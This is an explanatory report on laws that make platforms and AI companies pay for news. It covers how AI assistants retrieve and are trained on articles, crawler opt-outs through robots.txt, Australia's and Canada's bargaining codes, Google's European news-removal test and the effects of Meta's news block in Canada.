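# Payment mandates for news used by AI, and the risk that AI answers lose credible sources

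## How AI systems use news, and what a payment mandate requires

A payment mandate for news is a legal duty on a company to pay for the journalism it uses, or to pay a charge if it makes no deals with publishers. Australia passed such a law in 2021 and Canada in 2023, both aimed at the search engines and social networks through which many people find news. Publishers now want governments to cover the companies behind AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). They complain that a post on a social network links back to the newspaper's site, whereas an assistant gives the user the substance of the article. James Meese, a media scholar at RMIT University in Australia, draws this comparison in *‘Do it once, do it right’* (2026), an article from the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI), an Australian advocacy body. He considers generative AI a bigger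 threat to publishers than the older platforms.

A company under such a duty can also escape it by no longer using news, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did in Canada in 2023. If AI companies did the same, or if unpaid publishers blocked AI companies from their sites, assistants would have to answer questions about current events from whatever sources remained. How much harm that would do depends on how news reaches an assistant. Developers train models on old articles, and assistants look up new ones when a user asks.

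### From a question to a cited answer

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial chatbots on about 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. One question, from a February 2026 report, was which city would host the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The developers had finished gathering training data for all six chatbots before the test began, so the chatbots had to look up the answer.

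Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question, so that the model can answer from them. Google describes the steps in its developer documentation for Gemini. The model receives the user's question and determines whether a web search could improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries and runs them against a search index, a stored catalogue of web pages that crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) have already collected. The model then combines what the results contain and writes an answer with citations. Some assistants also fetch particular pages on the user's behalf while answering.

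Errors happen most easily in the middle step, when the system looks for the right article. Suzgun and colleagues gave each question about the day's news five possible answers and made the wrong ones plausible, so a model that found a different article on the same event would typically choose a wrong answer. Models that scored 89–97% with search scored 51–61% when the researchers switched it off. Blind guessing would score 20%, so the models' background knowledge helped, but only partly. The conditions were favourable, because the BBC is easy to find on the web and the questions were multiple choice. When the researchers asked for free answers instead, even the best systems scored 11–13% lower.

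Grounding is the practice of basing an answer on retrieved documents rather than on what the model learned in training. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example when an assistant accurately summarises a false story.

"Factual reliability" here means that an assistant answers questions about checkable events correctly and cites sources that support its answers. Suzgun and colleagues measured accuracy and citations separately because a model can name the right city but cite an irrelevant page, and a user who follows that citation cannot confirm the answer. The definition excludes matters of opinion, tone and political balance, which have no agreed correct answers.

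### What training does with an article

Developers train a model before release by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, on a large body of text. In the basic procedure, the model predicts each next word in a passage, and its parameters are then shifted slightly to bring the prediction closer to the real word. A news article is one of an enormous number of documents used this way, and its effect is spread across parameters that all the other documents have also shaped.

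That is why nobody can cleanly remove an article from a finished model. The model has no entry for the article that an engineer could delete, and the sure remedy, retraining from scratch without it, is very expensive. Anthropic's opt-out for websites reflects this limit. A site that blocks the company's training crawler signals that the site's "future materials" should stay out of training data, but existing models keep what they have already learned.

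Retrieval is far easier to reverse. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its instructions, and Google says a site that opts out of the AI features in Google Search generally disappears from them within a few days.

This difference also affects payment. An assistant retrieves news repeatedly, and the company can stop at any time if the price is too high. Models on the market have already been trained, so a law that charges for past copying would apply to a company even if it never used news again. Rita Matulionyte, a law scholar at Macquarie University whom PIJI interviewed, argues that a copyright solution should address past harm as well as future harm.

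### Crawlers and robots.txt

AI companies use separate crawlers for training, for building a search index, and for fetching a page at a user's request. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their crawlers' names, and a publisher can accept some and refuse others.

| Purpose | OpenAI's crawler | Anthropic's crawler | What happens if a site refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | The refusal tells the company to keep the site's content out of training |
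| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | OpenAI leaves the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a bare link may still appear; Anthropic warns of lower visibility |
| One user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Anthropic stops fetching the site's pages for users; OpenAI warns that the refusal "may not apply" |

A publisher normally refuses through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website in which the owner lists what crawlers may read. A newspaper that wanted to keep OpenAI from training on its journalism, while leaving its press releases open, could write:

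```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/
```

The first line names the crawler. The second blocks it from the whole site, because every address on the site begins with a slash. The last line allows it into one folder and overrides the block there, because crawlers follow the most specific rule that matches a page. The file does not mention OAI-SearchBot, so the newspaper can still appear in ChatGPT's search answers.

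Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for these files, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A publisher who wants to block crawlers has to require a login or set the server to refuse visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found news sites using this kind of server refusal alongside robots.txt.

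The companies also differ on what robots.txt covers. Anthropic says its crawlers honour it, including the one that fetches pages for users. OpenAI says a visit triggered by a user is not automatic crawling, which is why the table lists "may not apply". Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". So even if a publisher refuses everything in robots.txt, an assistant may still read a page because one person asked for it.

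Google's arrangements are harder to follow, because it runs both a search engine and an assistant and does not divide its controls neatly between training and retrieval. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, site owners can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse both the training of Gemini models and the grounding of answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. Rijo adds that this does not affect whether a site's content appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search. Site owners control that through a separate setting, which Google had opened to everyone by 1 September 2026, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*. The separate setting does not affect training.

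On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced support for one shared line in robots.txt that refuses AI training at every participating company, and an Anthropic engineer published the draft specification. The site owner writes `__usage_ai-training` where the name of a crawler would normally go. Anthropic says it has begun to recognise the signal and is rolling it out across its services. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives the other start dates as 1 February 2027 for Microsoft, early 2027 for Google, and "the coming months" for OpenAI. Google also plans to keep sites that use the line out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a newspaper that only wanted to stay out of training data would lose its place in those answers too.

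### Four kinds of payment mandate

A bargaining code requires a platform to negotiate payment with publishers and sends the two sides to arbitration if talks fail. Lawmakers often choose final-offer arbitration, in which each side names one figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. An extreme figure is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. How these codes work in practice depends heavily on whether the platform can avoid them by dropping news.

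A levy with offset is a charge on a company's revenue that shrinks when the company signs deals with publishers. Suppose the charge is $10 million and each dollar of deals cancels $1.50 of it. A company that signs about $6.7 million in deals owes no levy and spends a third less than if it had signed none. Australia's News Bargaining Incentive, which parliament passed in August 2026, applies this design to search engines and social networks but does not cover generative AI.

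A statutory licence gives permission by law to use works for a set fee, and the owner cannot refuse. Matulionyte's example is the scheme for Australian schools and universities. They pay a collecting society, which gathers fees on behalf of many copyright owners and distributes the money among them. A licence of this kind for AI would guarantee access to every newspaper, whether or not the newspaper agreed.

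Under collective licensing, an organisation negotiates one agreement for many publishers, which mostly helps outlets too small to secure negotiations with an AI company on their own. Extended collective licensing also covers publishers that never joined the organisation, unless they opt out. Collective licensing is a mandate only when the law adds compulsion, for instance by making unlicensed use illegal or by obliging AI companies to bargain. Otherwise, an AI company can decline the collective offer.

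A levy can be charged on an AI company's revenue whether or not the company shows any news, in which case it saves nothing by dropping news. Under a statutory or collective licence, by contrast, a company pays because it uses the work, and a bargaining code usually covers a platform because it carries news.

All of these differ from a voluntary licence, which a publisher and a company both choose to sign. The Guardian and News Corp have such deals with OpenAI. In July 2026 the Australian group Nine Entertainment agreed that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, could draw on its publications during AI searches. Copilot will reportedly show headlines, snippets and summaries and send readers to the original site for the full article. As PIJI describes it, the deal covers retrieval. AI companies have made few agreements with smaller publishers. In one collective attempt, the News/Media Alliance, which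 represents more than 2,000 organisations in the United States, announced a deal in March 2026 with the AI startup Bria.

### Exclusion and blocking

News can disappear from AI answers because the publisher withdraws it or because the AI company stops showing or using it, which is called exclusion. Exclusion takes little engineering, since the company can remove a list of sites from its search index or filter them out of the results before the model sees them. Anthropic already lets outside developers who build on Claude do something similar by listing the domains a web search may use or must leave out. A company that wants to avoid a national payment law has a strong incentive to drop all the outlets the law covers, regardless of their quality.

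Each publisher decides for itself whether to block AI crawlers. The quality of the accessible pool, the sites that an AI system may still read and cite, depends on which publishers block crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

An assistant still answers questions about the news after a publisher opts out. Google's help page for its search setting, *Search generative AI control*, warns site owners who opt out that content from other sites will remain in the AI features and "may appear similar to yours". Users may lose nothing if a rival newspaper covered the same event, but if only the paper that opted out sent a reporter, the assistant has to rely on second-hand accounts or on what its model learned before the event.

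## When a duty to pay brings a deal, and when it brings withdrawal

Google and Meta both faced news bargaining codes in Australia in 2021 and in Canada in 2023. Google threatened to pull out both times but ended up paying. Meta blocked news both times, briefly in Australia and from August 2023 in Canada. Each company had to compare what the law might cost it with what it would lose by carrying no news. The cost of the law depended heavily on how lawmakers had drafted it. Only the company can measure what it would lose without news, and Google has published one serious attempt to do so.

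### Australia's code of 2021

Australia's government wrote its code because most newspapers needed Google and Facebook, which could manage without any one newspaper. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the code's first year, describes a five-step process.

1. A news business registers with the media regulator, which checks that it qualifies. By late 2022, 34 businesses had registered.
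2. A minister designates a platform, which makes the code's duties binding on it. The minister must first consider whether the platform has much more bargaining power than news businesses, and whether it has already made a significant contribution to the news industry through deals. The platform gets 30 days' notice.
3. The platform and the registered businesses negotiate in good faith.
4. If they cannot agree, a mediator tries to bring them together.
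5. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to final-offer arbitration. The arbitrators consider, among other things, how much each side benefits from the other, and they cannot order a publisher to pay a platform.

Suppose the arbitrators think $25 million would be fair. If the publisher asks for $50 million and the platform offers $10 million, they will pick the $10 million, because it is closer. If the publisher had asked for $35 million, it would have won.

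The government has never designated a platform under the code, so no arbitrator has ever chosen an offer. Google and Facebook signed their deals outside the code to avoid being brought under it.

Facebook helped shape that arrangement. In February 2021, while parliament was considering the bill, it stopped showing news to Australians. Google had suggested that it might not be able to keep its services running there. Facebook restored news once the government agreed to change the bill. Michael Davis, a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), wrote in UTS's *Scraping AI for dollars* (2023) that the block "prompted significant amendments". The most important was the second test in step 2, which required the minister to consider existing deals before designating a platform. The government also added the notice period and the mediation step. According to the technology news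 site InnovationAus, these last-minute changes allowed Facebook and Google to escape designation. A platform could now stay outside the code by signing enough deals with publishers it chose, at prices it had agreed to.

Deals followed quickly. The Treasury counted 23 signed by Google and 13 by Meta, and one of Google's covered 24 small publishers. Nine Entertainment, one of the country's largest media groups, told the Treasury that few if any would have happened without the law. Nine benefited from the code, so its claim alone is not conclusive, but the timing supports it, because Google and Facebook had not bargained with Australian publishers over payment for content before the government moved to make them.

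No outsider knows what the deals were worth, because the contracts are confidential and neither the platforms nor the publishers would show them to the Treasury. The estimates mostly trace back to Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator and was the code's chief architect. According to AdNews' *Rod Sims says Facebook should be forced to negotiate with publishers*, Sims wrote in 2022 that he did not know the exact amount but that it was clearly well over A$200 million a year. He reckoned that A$200 million was probably more than 20% of the news businesses' combined operating earnings. Sims (2024), in *Should a big tech tax firm journalism in Australia*, put the total at up to A$250 million a year. UTS (2022) repeated a reported figure of more than A$250 million but said nobody could give an accurate one. The estimates are probably the right order of magnitude, though Sims has a stake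 in the code's reputation.

Some of the money reached newsrooms. The ABC, the national public broadcaster, used its share to fill 57 regional positions, and Guardian Australia added more than 40 journalists, though it did not credit all of them to the deals. But the platforms decided who got paid. Google signed with SBS, the multicultural public broadcaster, and with The Conversation, a site on which academics write for the public. Meta refused to negotiate with either, and told the Treasury that its budget was limited and that some businesses would inevitably go without. According to the commercial radio industry, 95% of its networks could not get a deal with Meta, and 90% could not get one with Google.

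In 2024 Meta declined to renew its three-year agreements, and the government had no good way to respond. It could have designated Meta, but the code binds a platform only if it carries news, and Meta had already shown that it was willing to stop. Designation could also have hurt publishers. Several businesses told the Treasury that existing contracts had clauses that would end them if the government designated the platform. The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* traces the 2026 levy to platforms' ability to avoid the code by dropping news. The levy is due whether or not a platform carries news.

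### Canada's trigger and its exemption

Canada's parliament copied the Australian approach but left out the minister's discretion. The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) covers any platform that makes news available and has significantly more bargaining power than news businesses. Under the Act, making news available includes reproducing any portion of a news item and helping people reach it "by any means, including an index, aggregation or ranking". A search engine that shows only a headline and a link is therefore making news available.

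The government set the thresholds later, in the Canada Gazette's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024). The law applies to a search engine or social network that reaches at least 20 million people a month in Canada and whose owner has global revenue above C$1 billion. Only Google and Meta's Facebook met these thresholds, according to the Ottawa business news site OBJ. A company that meets them must report itself to the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, within 180 days, without a minister having to designate it. Unless it is exempt, it must bargain with news businesses, and final-offer arbitration follows if the talks fail.

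A company can avoid the bargaining duty by making its own agreements first and asking the CRTC for an exemption. Together, the agreements have to meet eight criteria. Among other things, they must pay fairly, help sustain Canadian news, and reach independent local outlets, Indigenous outlets and French- or English-speaking minorities. In Australia, a platform could pick its own partners and satisfy the minister with a reasonable number of deals. The Canadian criteria made that much harder, because a regulator would judge which outlets had been left out.

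Google objected above all to the open-ended price. The draft regulations of September 2023 included a formula for the contribution an exempt platform would have to make, and OBJ's headline figure was C$230 million for Google and Meta together. Google complained that the formula set a minimum but no maximum, exposing it to unlimited liability. Several news businesses agreed, because they feared what Google's departure would do to them. Google also disliked arbitration with many separate outlets, arguing that some would "hold out" for an award instead of negotiating in good faith (Patriquin, 2023, *Federal government, Google reach $100M deal on Online News Act*).

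The government gave way on both. Under the final regulations, Canada's largest search engine meets the sustainability criterion by paying C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and it can do so through a single agreement with one group of publishers. The regulations also state that agreements need not pay for links as such, a clause the government added after Google complained of a "link tax". According to the radio station 102.3 The Wave, Google had said it expected a figure closer to C$100 million, based on an earlier estimate from government officials. Taylor Owen, a public policy scholar quoted in *Expert*, a McGill University notice for journalists, thought Google's opposition had always been a tactic to get the lowest possible cap. He may be right, but a company that sincerely feared an unlimited bill would also have pushed for a low cap.

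In October 2024 the regulator granted Google a five-year exemption. The CRTC (2024) found that more than 600 news businesses, with 1,435 outlets, had answered Google's call for applicants. The Canadian Journalism Collective divides the money according to how many staff, excluding freelancers, each business employs to produce online news. The public broadcaster can receive at most 7% of the total and other broadcasters at most 30%. Google no longer has any say in who gets what, whereas in Australia it did.

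Meta announced on 18 July 2023 that it would end news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and did so in August, a month before the draft formula appeared. The fixed sum that came later applied only to the largest search engine, so Meta never turned down the terms that Google accepted. But there is some reason to doubt that it would have taken them. In Australia it faced no arbitrator, had chosen its own partners and prices, and still declined to renew its deals. A social network is also probably hurt less than a search engine by having no news. Other posts fill the gap on Facebook, but a person who asks Google about the day's events notices if nothing useful comes back.

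### A model of the bargain

Let L be the amount a platform would lose in a year if it carried no news, M the amount publishers would lose if the platform dropped them, and p the payment from the platform to the publishers. If they reach a deal, the platform is better off by L − p than it would be without news, and the publishers are better off by M + p. Economists often assume that two equally patient bargainers split the gains equally. Setting L − p equal to M + p gives

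p = (L − M) / 2

The payment depends on the difference between the two losses. If the platform would lose L = $100 million without a deal and the publishers would lose M = $300 million, then p = −$100 million. The publishers would pay the platform $100 million, and each side would gain $200 million from the arrangement. Platforms do not normally charge for ordinary links, so in practice the payment is zero. Whenever M exceeds L, publishers who bargain without a law behind them get nothing, even though the platform earns money from their work.

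If an arbitrator sets the payment at 80, the platform pays, since leaving would cost it 100. If the award is 120, the platform saves 20 by dropping news, and the publishers lose 300 and receive no payment. Uncertainty about the award can also make a platform leave. If a binding award is equally likely to be 60 or 160, the platform expects to pay 110 on average and will do better to leave before the arbitration starts, even though it would have accepted a fixed payment of 90. This is a reasonable account of why Google wanted a cap on its payments in Canada, and it explains why some publishers lobbied alongside it for a cap on their own income.

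Suppose the platform owes a charge, T, of 250 whether or not it carries news, and that deals with publishers cancel the charge. If the platform leaves, it loses the 100 and also owes the 250, so the most it would pay for a deal rises from L to L + T, or 350. The equal split rises to (L + T − M)/2, which is 25. If the government gives the money from the charge to the publishers, they lose less if talks fail, and the equal split rises to 150.

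| Rule | Platform's loss if it drops news | Most it would pay for a deal | Payment if the gains split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | 100 | −100, in practice 0 |
| Charge of 250, which the government keeps | 350 | 350 | 25 |
| Charge of 250, which the government gives to publishers | 350 | 350 | 150 |

The limit of 350 applies only if a platform without deals must also stop showing news. If it can keep showing news by paying the charge, it will never pay more than 250 for deals, because the 250 charge already lets it show the news it wants. Publishers can push the price above 250 only if they can withhold their work, for example by blocking the platform together.

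The model treats publishers as a single bargainer, so L is the platform's loss if they all withdraw together. If the platform loses one newspaper out of fifty, readers mostly find the same stories in the other forty-nine, and the platform loses almost nothing. Fifty such losses add up to much less than L. *Why Google's impressive value-of-news study has serious shortcomings* (Duncan, 2025), by a former newspaper executive, argues more bluntly that a single suppressed publisher has no leverage. Without a law, a platform therefore prefers to negotiate with publishers one by one. Once it faces hundreds of arbitrations under a law, as in Canada, it may prefer to make a single payment to one collective.

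Precedent is another cost that the formula omits. Suppose a company would lose 100 by dropping news in one country, and publishers there ask for only 60. It should pay, unless paying would encourage other governments to demand another 80 in total, which would make leaving cheaper. The concern is realistic because Canada modelled its law on Australia's. When Canada's heritage minister announced the Google agreement, she also reserved the right to reopen the regulations if publishers got better terms elsewhere. Neither Meta nor Google has published an estimate of this cost, so it is hard to tell how much of Meta's decision came from the value of news and how much from the wish to discourage the next law.

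### Google's tests of removing news

A company can in principle measure L by hiding news from some users and seeing how its revenue changes. Google has announced two such tests.

The first was in California, where legislators were considering a bill to make platforms pay for linking to news. In April 2024, *Why the California Journalism Preservation Act is putting support of the news* (Zaidi, 2024), by Google's head of news partnerships, announced that Google would remove links to California news sites for a small percentage of users in the state and pause further investment in Californian news. It called the bill's financial exposure "uncapped", the complaint Google had made in Canada. BNN Bloomberg (2024) asked how long the test would last, how many people it would affect and which outlets it covered, but Google declined to answer. Google gave no results in the announcement or in its August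 update, when it settled with the state on a public-private partnership instead of the bill. Without results, the test provides no evidence about L, though it did show legislators what a withdrawal might look like.

The second test was much more serious. Since 2019, EU law has given press publishers a right over extended previews of their articles, and Google says it has licensing agreements covering more than 4,400 publications as a result. Publishers and regulators kept asking what news was worth to the company. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes how Google, where Liu is a director of economics, tried to measure that value.

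Google randomly assigned 1% of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain to a group that would see no results from European press publishers, and another 1% to a comparison group that saw everything as usual. The removal covered 13,409 web domains in Search, Google News and Discover, the feed of suggested articles that Google shows on phones. It ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, and users stayed in the same group throughout so that they had time to change their habits. Google first ran a dummy version with no visible change to check that the groups behaved alike. Some blocked articles still got through, but clicks on the affected sites fell by 96% or more on all three services.

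These are the differences between the two groups over the last four weeks. The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, Google could not distinguish the effect from no effect.

| Measure | Change without news | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of Search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
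| Daily users of Google News | +1.54% | −0.55% to +3.62% |
| Ad revenue from Search | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Ad revenue from Discover | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
| Ad revenue from all Google services | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

People used Google slightly less, and Google earned about as much as before. Liu's explanation is that Google earned little or nothing on the lost searches. That fits Google's claim that news makes up about 2% of searches and that it rarely shows ads beside them. Discover, which depends more on articles, was still losing users when the test ended, and Liu projected an eventual loss of about 7.3%. Its ad revenue fell by 9–10% in Belgium and Denmark, but Discover contributes little to Google's total.

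Publishers immediately rejected the findings, and Maher (2025) collected their reactions in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*. Some simply distrusted Google, which is a weak argument. Duncan, who is no ally of Google's, thought the test's technical quality was high. In August 2025, Google reported in a note added to Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025) that an outside firm, Coalfire, had confirmed the setup and calculations. The stronger objections concern what the test could measure, and accurate calculations do not resolve them.

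Users in the test did not know that news was missing, so a reader who could not find an article would probably have assumed that the paper had not covered the story. If Google dropped European news for everyone, newspapers would report it on their front pages, and some readers would change their default search engine. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who is suing Google on behalf of publishers, argued that nobody should be surprised if users stay with a near-monopolist for ten weeks when it gives them neither a warning nor an alternative. Duncan added that a ban on news would give an advantage to competitors that still offered it. Apple and Samsung, which Google pays to be the default on their phones, might also object to a search engine that could not handle the national news. He compared the test to pulling one leg off a centipede and then deciding that legs do not matter. The strongest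 objection seems to be that an experiment on 1% of users can measure how much one person's habits change, but not what happens when everyone knows about the change and rivals respond.

The removal was also incomplete, because news from outside Europe and social networks stayed. YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Pinterest and Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, gained the most clicks. For someone following the American election, the British and American press was a decent substitute. The test is therefore weak evidence of what Google would lose with no news at all. It does match the situation under a European payment law, which would cover European publishers and leave Google free to show the others.

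Duncan also pointed out that the eight countries excluded Germany and France, which have larger press sectors and together account for more of the EU's digital advertising. According to the trade body News Media Europe, France was left out because French magazine publishers had persuaded a court to suspend the test there. Duncan worried too that the test ran through the Christmas shopping season. Random assignment partly addresses this, because the season affected both groups. But when commercial searches bring in unusually high revenue, any loss from news is a smaller percentage of the total, so the season may have hidden a small effect.

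Another complaint was that Google counted daily users instead of searches, so someone who went from ten searches a day to eight still counted as one daily user. David Buttle, formerly of the *Financial Times*, thought this understated the decline. Google replied that what mattered was revenue, which had not fallen. Google is right on the narrow question of ad income during those weeks.

Google's payment in Canada can be roughly compared with what it stood to lose. Online advertising in Canada brought in C$12.3 billion in 2021, and Google and Meta together took 79% of it, or about C$9.7 billion. If Google had earned all C$9.7 billion and lost 0.49% of it, the largest loss the European data allow for all Google services, it would have lost about C$48 million a year. Google agreed to pay C$100 million. The comparison is loose because revenue has grown since 2021 and Canadians may differ from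 Europeans, but the true gap is probably wider because much of the C$9.7 billion went to Meta.

So Google either paid far more than news was worth to it or, more plausibly, paid for something that the test did not capture. It may have wanted to avoid losing users once they noticed that news was missing, to avoid trouble with regulators over a withdrawal, or to have a settlement that it could point to elsewhere as a reasonable price. In the model, L includes all of these. Publishers who cite the test's critics, and Google when it cites the test, are each describing part of L.

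### Free-riding or free traffic

Publishers say platforms free-ride on journalism. Davis argued more generally that platforms capture markets by making money from content they get for free while doing their best to keep users from leaving. Google says publishers are the ones who benefit. In *Our testimony to the California Senate Judiciary Committee* (Zaidi, 2024), its representative told legislators that Search sends billions of visits to websites every day, that each site decides whether Google may link to it, and that a law would force Google to pay publishers for free traffic they had chosen to accept.

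The two claims are compatible, since L and M can both be positive. The two sides disagree about which is larger, and each chooses figures that support its view. Google says that 2% of searches are about news. According to a letter opposing the Californian test, quoted by the public broadcaster KQED, about 40% of Google's results contain news articles. Both figures may be true, since a search for a company, an illness or a film can turn up a news article without being a search for news. In the European test, Google removed news articles from every kind of search and saw no measurable fall in ad revenue. If news had been making the other searches much more valuable, some fall should have appeared.

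Publishers' losses are less certain. In the European test they lost nearly all the clicks they would have received from the affected users, but nobody has published data on how many of those readers went to the newspapers' own sites instead. There is better evidence on this from Canada, at least for social media. Publishers rarely remove themselves from Google's index, though they could do so with a line or two in robots.txt. A publisher that left alone would lose traffic to its competitors, so staying shows that links are valuable to each publisher, but not that the price is fair.

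The Australian Treasury says the code aims to make platforms pay where they generate more value from news than the publisher gets from having the platform distribute it, which is close to the condition L > M. According to Google's evidence, this condition often fails, and the Treasury accepted that some publishers might receive "minimal, if any" money from an arbitrator. The A$200 million or more a year is therefore better explained by the threat of designation than by any finding that platforms owed it.

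But M is large because one search engine dominates the market, not simply because the platform is generous. L is small for the same reason, since users have nowhere better to go. Höppner and Duncan both read the European results as evidence that Google can make its product worse without losing money. If ten search engines shared the market, being dropped by one might cost publishers 30 instead of 300, while the engine that dropped news might lose 50, because its users could easily switch to another. The equal split would then be a payment of 10 to the publishers, even though the journalism had not changed. Someone who thinks prices should reflect a competitive market can therefore accept every number in Google's report and still favour a payment law, provided the platform cannot escape it by leaving.

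Google's argument from free traffic also depends on people clicking. Davis thought the clearest case for payment was an AI system that rewrites a news story and gives no direct link to it. A publisher that gets few visits from a service loses little when the service drops it. If L stays at 100 and M falls to 20, the equal split is a payment of 40. The publishers would not need a law to get it, provided they could stop the company from using their work.

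## What happened when Meta blocked news in Canada

Since August 2023, Meta has blocked posts from Canadian and foreign news outlets in Canada to avoid bargaining under the Online News Act. It also stops ordinary users there from sharing links to these outlets. Canadians who open a news outlet's Facebook page see a notice instead of posts. On the page of the French news agency AFP, it reads "People in Canada can't see this content", according to AFP reporter Roley (2025). Meta's 2021 block in Australia lasted just over a week, too short to show much. The Canadian block has lasted more than three years, and researchers have measured some of its effects well but have barely measured others.

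### Engagement with Canadian news outlets

The fullest record comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, which published two studies in 2024. For the first, Parker, Park and colleagues (2024), in *When journalism is turned off*, collected Facebook posts from 1 June to 31 December 2023. The block took full effect on 9 August, so they had about ten weeks before it and twenty-one after. The posts came from:

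- the pages of 987 Canadian news outlets, most of them local
- 183 other pages that often post about Canadian affairs, such as those of politicians, advocacy groups and commentators
- 589 public groups that discuss politics or local matters, all of which had regularly shared Canadian news.

The researchers downloaded the posts through CrowdTangle, a tool Meta then offered for tracking public content. They compared engagement, meaning reactions, comments and shares, before and after the block.

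Engagement fell by about 64% for national outlets and about 85% for local ones. National outlets posted 63% as much as before and local ones 47%, and almost half the local outlets had stopped posting entirely by the end of September. So each remaining post from a local outlet drew, on average, about a third of its former engagement, and each post from a national outlet a little over half. Some of the remaining engagement probably came from abroad, because a number of outlets kept posting sport and entertainment for readers outside Canada. Meta had also overlooked a few outlets.

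Changes in how often politicians and commentators posted on their pages, and in the engagement they received, did not coincide with the block. The groups published more than 1.5 million posts over the seven months, with no change in volume or average reactions. In case a few prolific members were masking the departure of others, the researchers also counted how many different people posted in 60 of the groups, and that number held steady.

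These are before-and-after comparisons, and Parker and colleagues say they lacked a good control group. They used the commentators' pages as one, but those pages might have gained readers looking for news while losing others who had left Facebook, and the two effects could cancel out. Facebook was also showing less news generally. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news fell by a cumulative 78%, approximately, starting in February 2021, when Meta announced that it would give news less prominence. Some of the Canadian loss would therefore have happened without the block. But a decline spread over years poorly explains losses that began within weeks of 9 August, so the block must account for most of them.

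The second study, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024), covered Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. It compared 26 May to 19 June 2023, just before parliament passed the Act, with the same weeks of 2024, which removes seasonal differences. Outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and regained little of it elsewhere. Engagement rose by 24% on TikTok, fell by 22% on YouTube and stayed level on X, a net gain of 600,000 engagements a month. Across all five platforms, the net loss was 8.2 million engagements a month, or 43%.

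The observatory also estimated that Canadians saw news 11 million fewer times a day. This estimate is less certain, because the observatory could not count views and instead multiplied the lost engagement by ratios from American research, which found 18 views for each engagement on Facebook and 57 on Instagram.

Of the 770 outlets that had been active on social media in June 2023, 215 were no longer posting on any platform a year later, including 212 of the 713 local outlets in the sample (30%). Journalists have sometimes misread the total as a count of closures. A guest on the American radio programme Marketplace (2025) said more than 200 outlets had "gone under", but a newspaper can stop posting on social media and still publish. Closures are rarer. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from Canada's largest media union to the culture minister, says that 142 local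 outlets closed over the past five years. The union does not attribute them to Meta.

### Who noticed

In July 2024 the observatory surveyed 1,463 Canadian adults, and only 22% knew that news was unavailable on Facebook and Instagram. The figure was 35% among people who used either platform and about half among those who used them for news. About 70% of Facebook users said they still read, watched or shared news there.

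The 22% may understate how many people had noticed a change. The survey asked whether people in Canada could see content posted by news organisations on each platform. Someone who kept seeing pictures of newspaper articles could reasonably answer yes, and 36% of users said they had seen content from news organisations or links to it in the previous six months. Still, the result is relevant to Google's European test, whose critics expected users to switch to a competitor if a company dropped news openly. In Canada the press reported the block and the prime minister condemned it, but a year later most people did not know about it.

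Blocking news seems to have done negligible harm to Meta's social networks. The number of daily Facebook users in Canada and the time they spent on it stayed roughly the same in the first weeks after the block, according to PYMNTS's *Canada's News Block on Meta Has Minimal Impact on User Engagement* (2023). Meta says that links to news make up less than 3% of what people see in their feeds.

### What filled the feeds

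Meta's block applies to links, pages and accounts, so users can get around it by posting a picture of an article. Parker and colleagues used an image-recognition model to find news stories among 45,033 images from the 60 groups. Posts containing a screenshot of Canadian news rose from about 19 a week before the block to about 68 after it. Over the same period, posts linking to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week in the political groups, so screenshots replaced perhaps a quarter of the lost links. But the screenshots posted after the block drew about as many reactions in total as the links had before it.

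People mostly posted screenshots from the larger national outlets, Parker told Nieman Lab in *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* (2024). They often posted a headline and one important paragraph, and sometimes the whole article. Other users altered a link slightly to get past Meta's filter and explained how to repair it, or linked to the outlet's post on X. This kept some reporting in circulation, but a screenshot brings the newspaper no visits or advertising income, and a reader who sees only the headline cannot check the rest.

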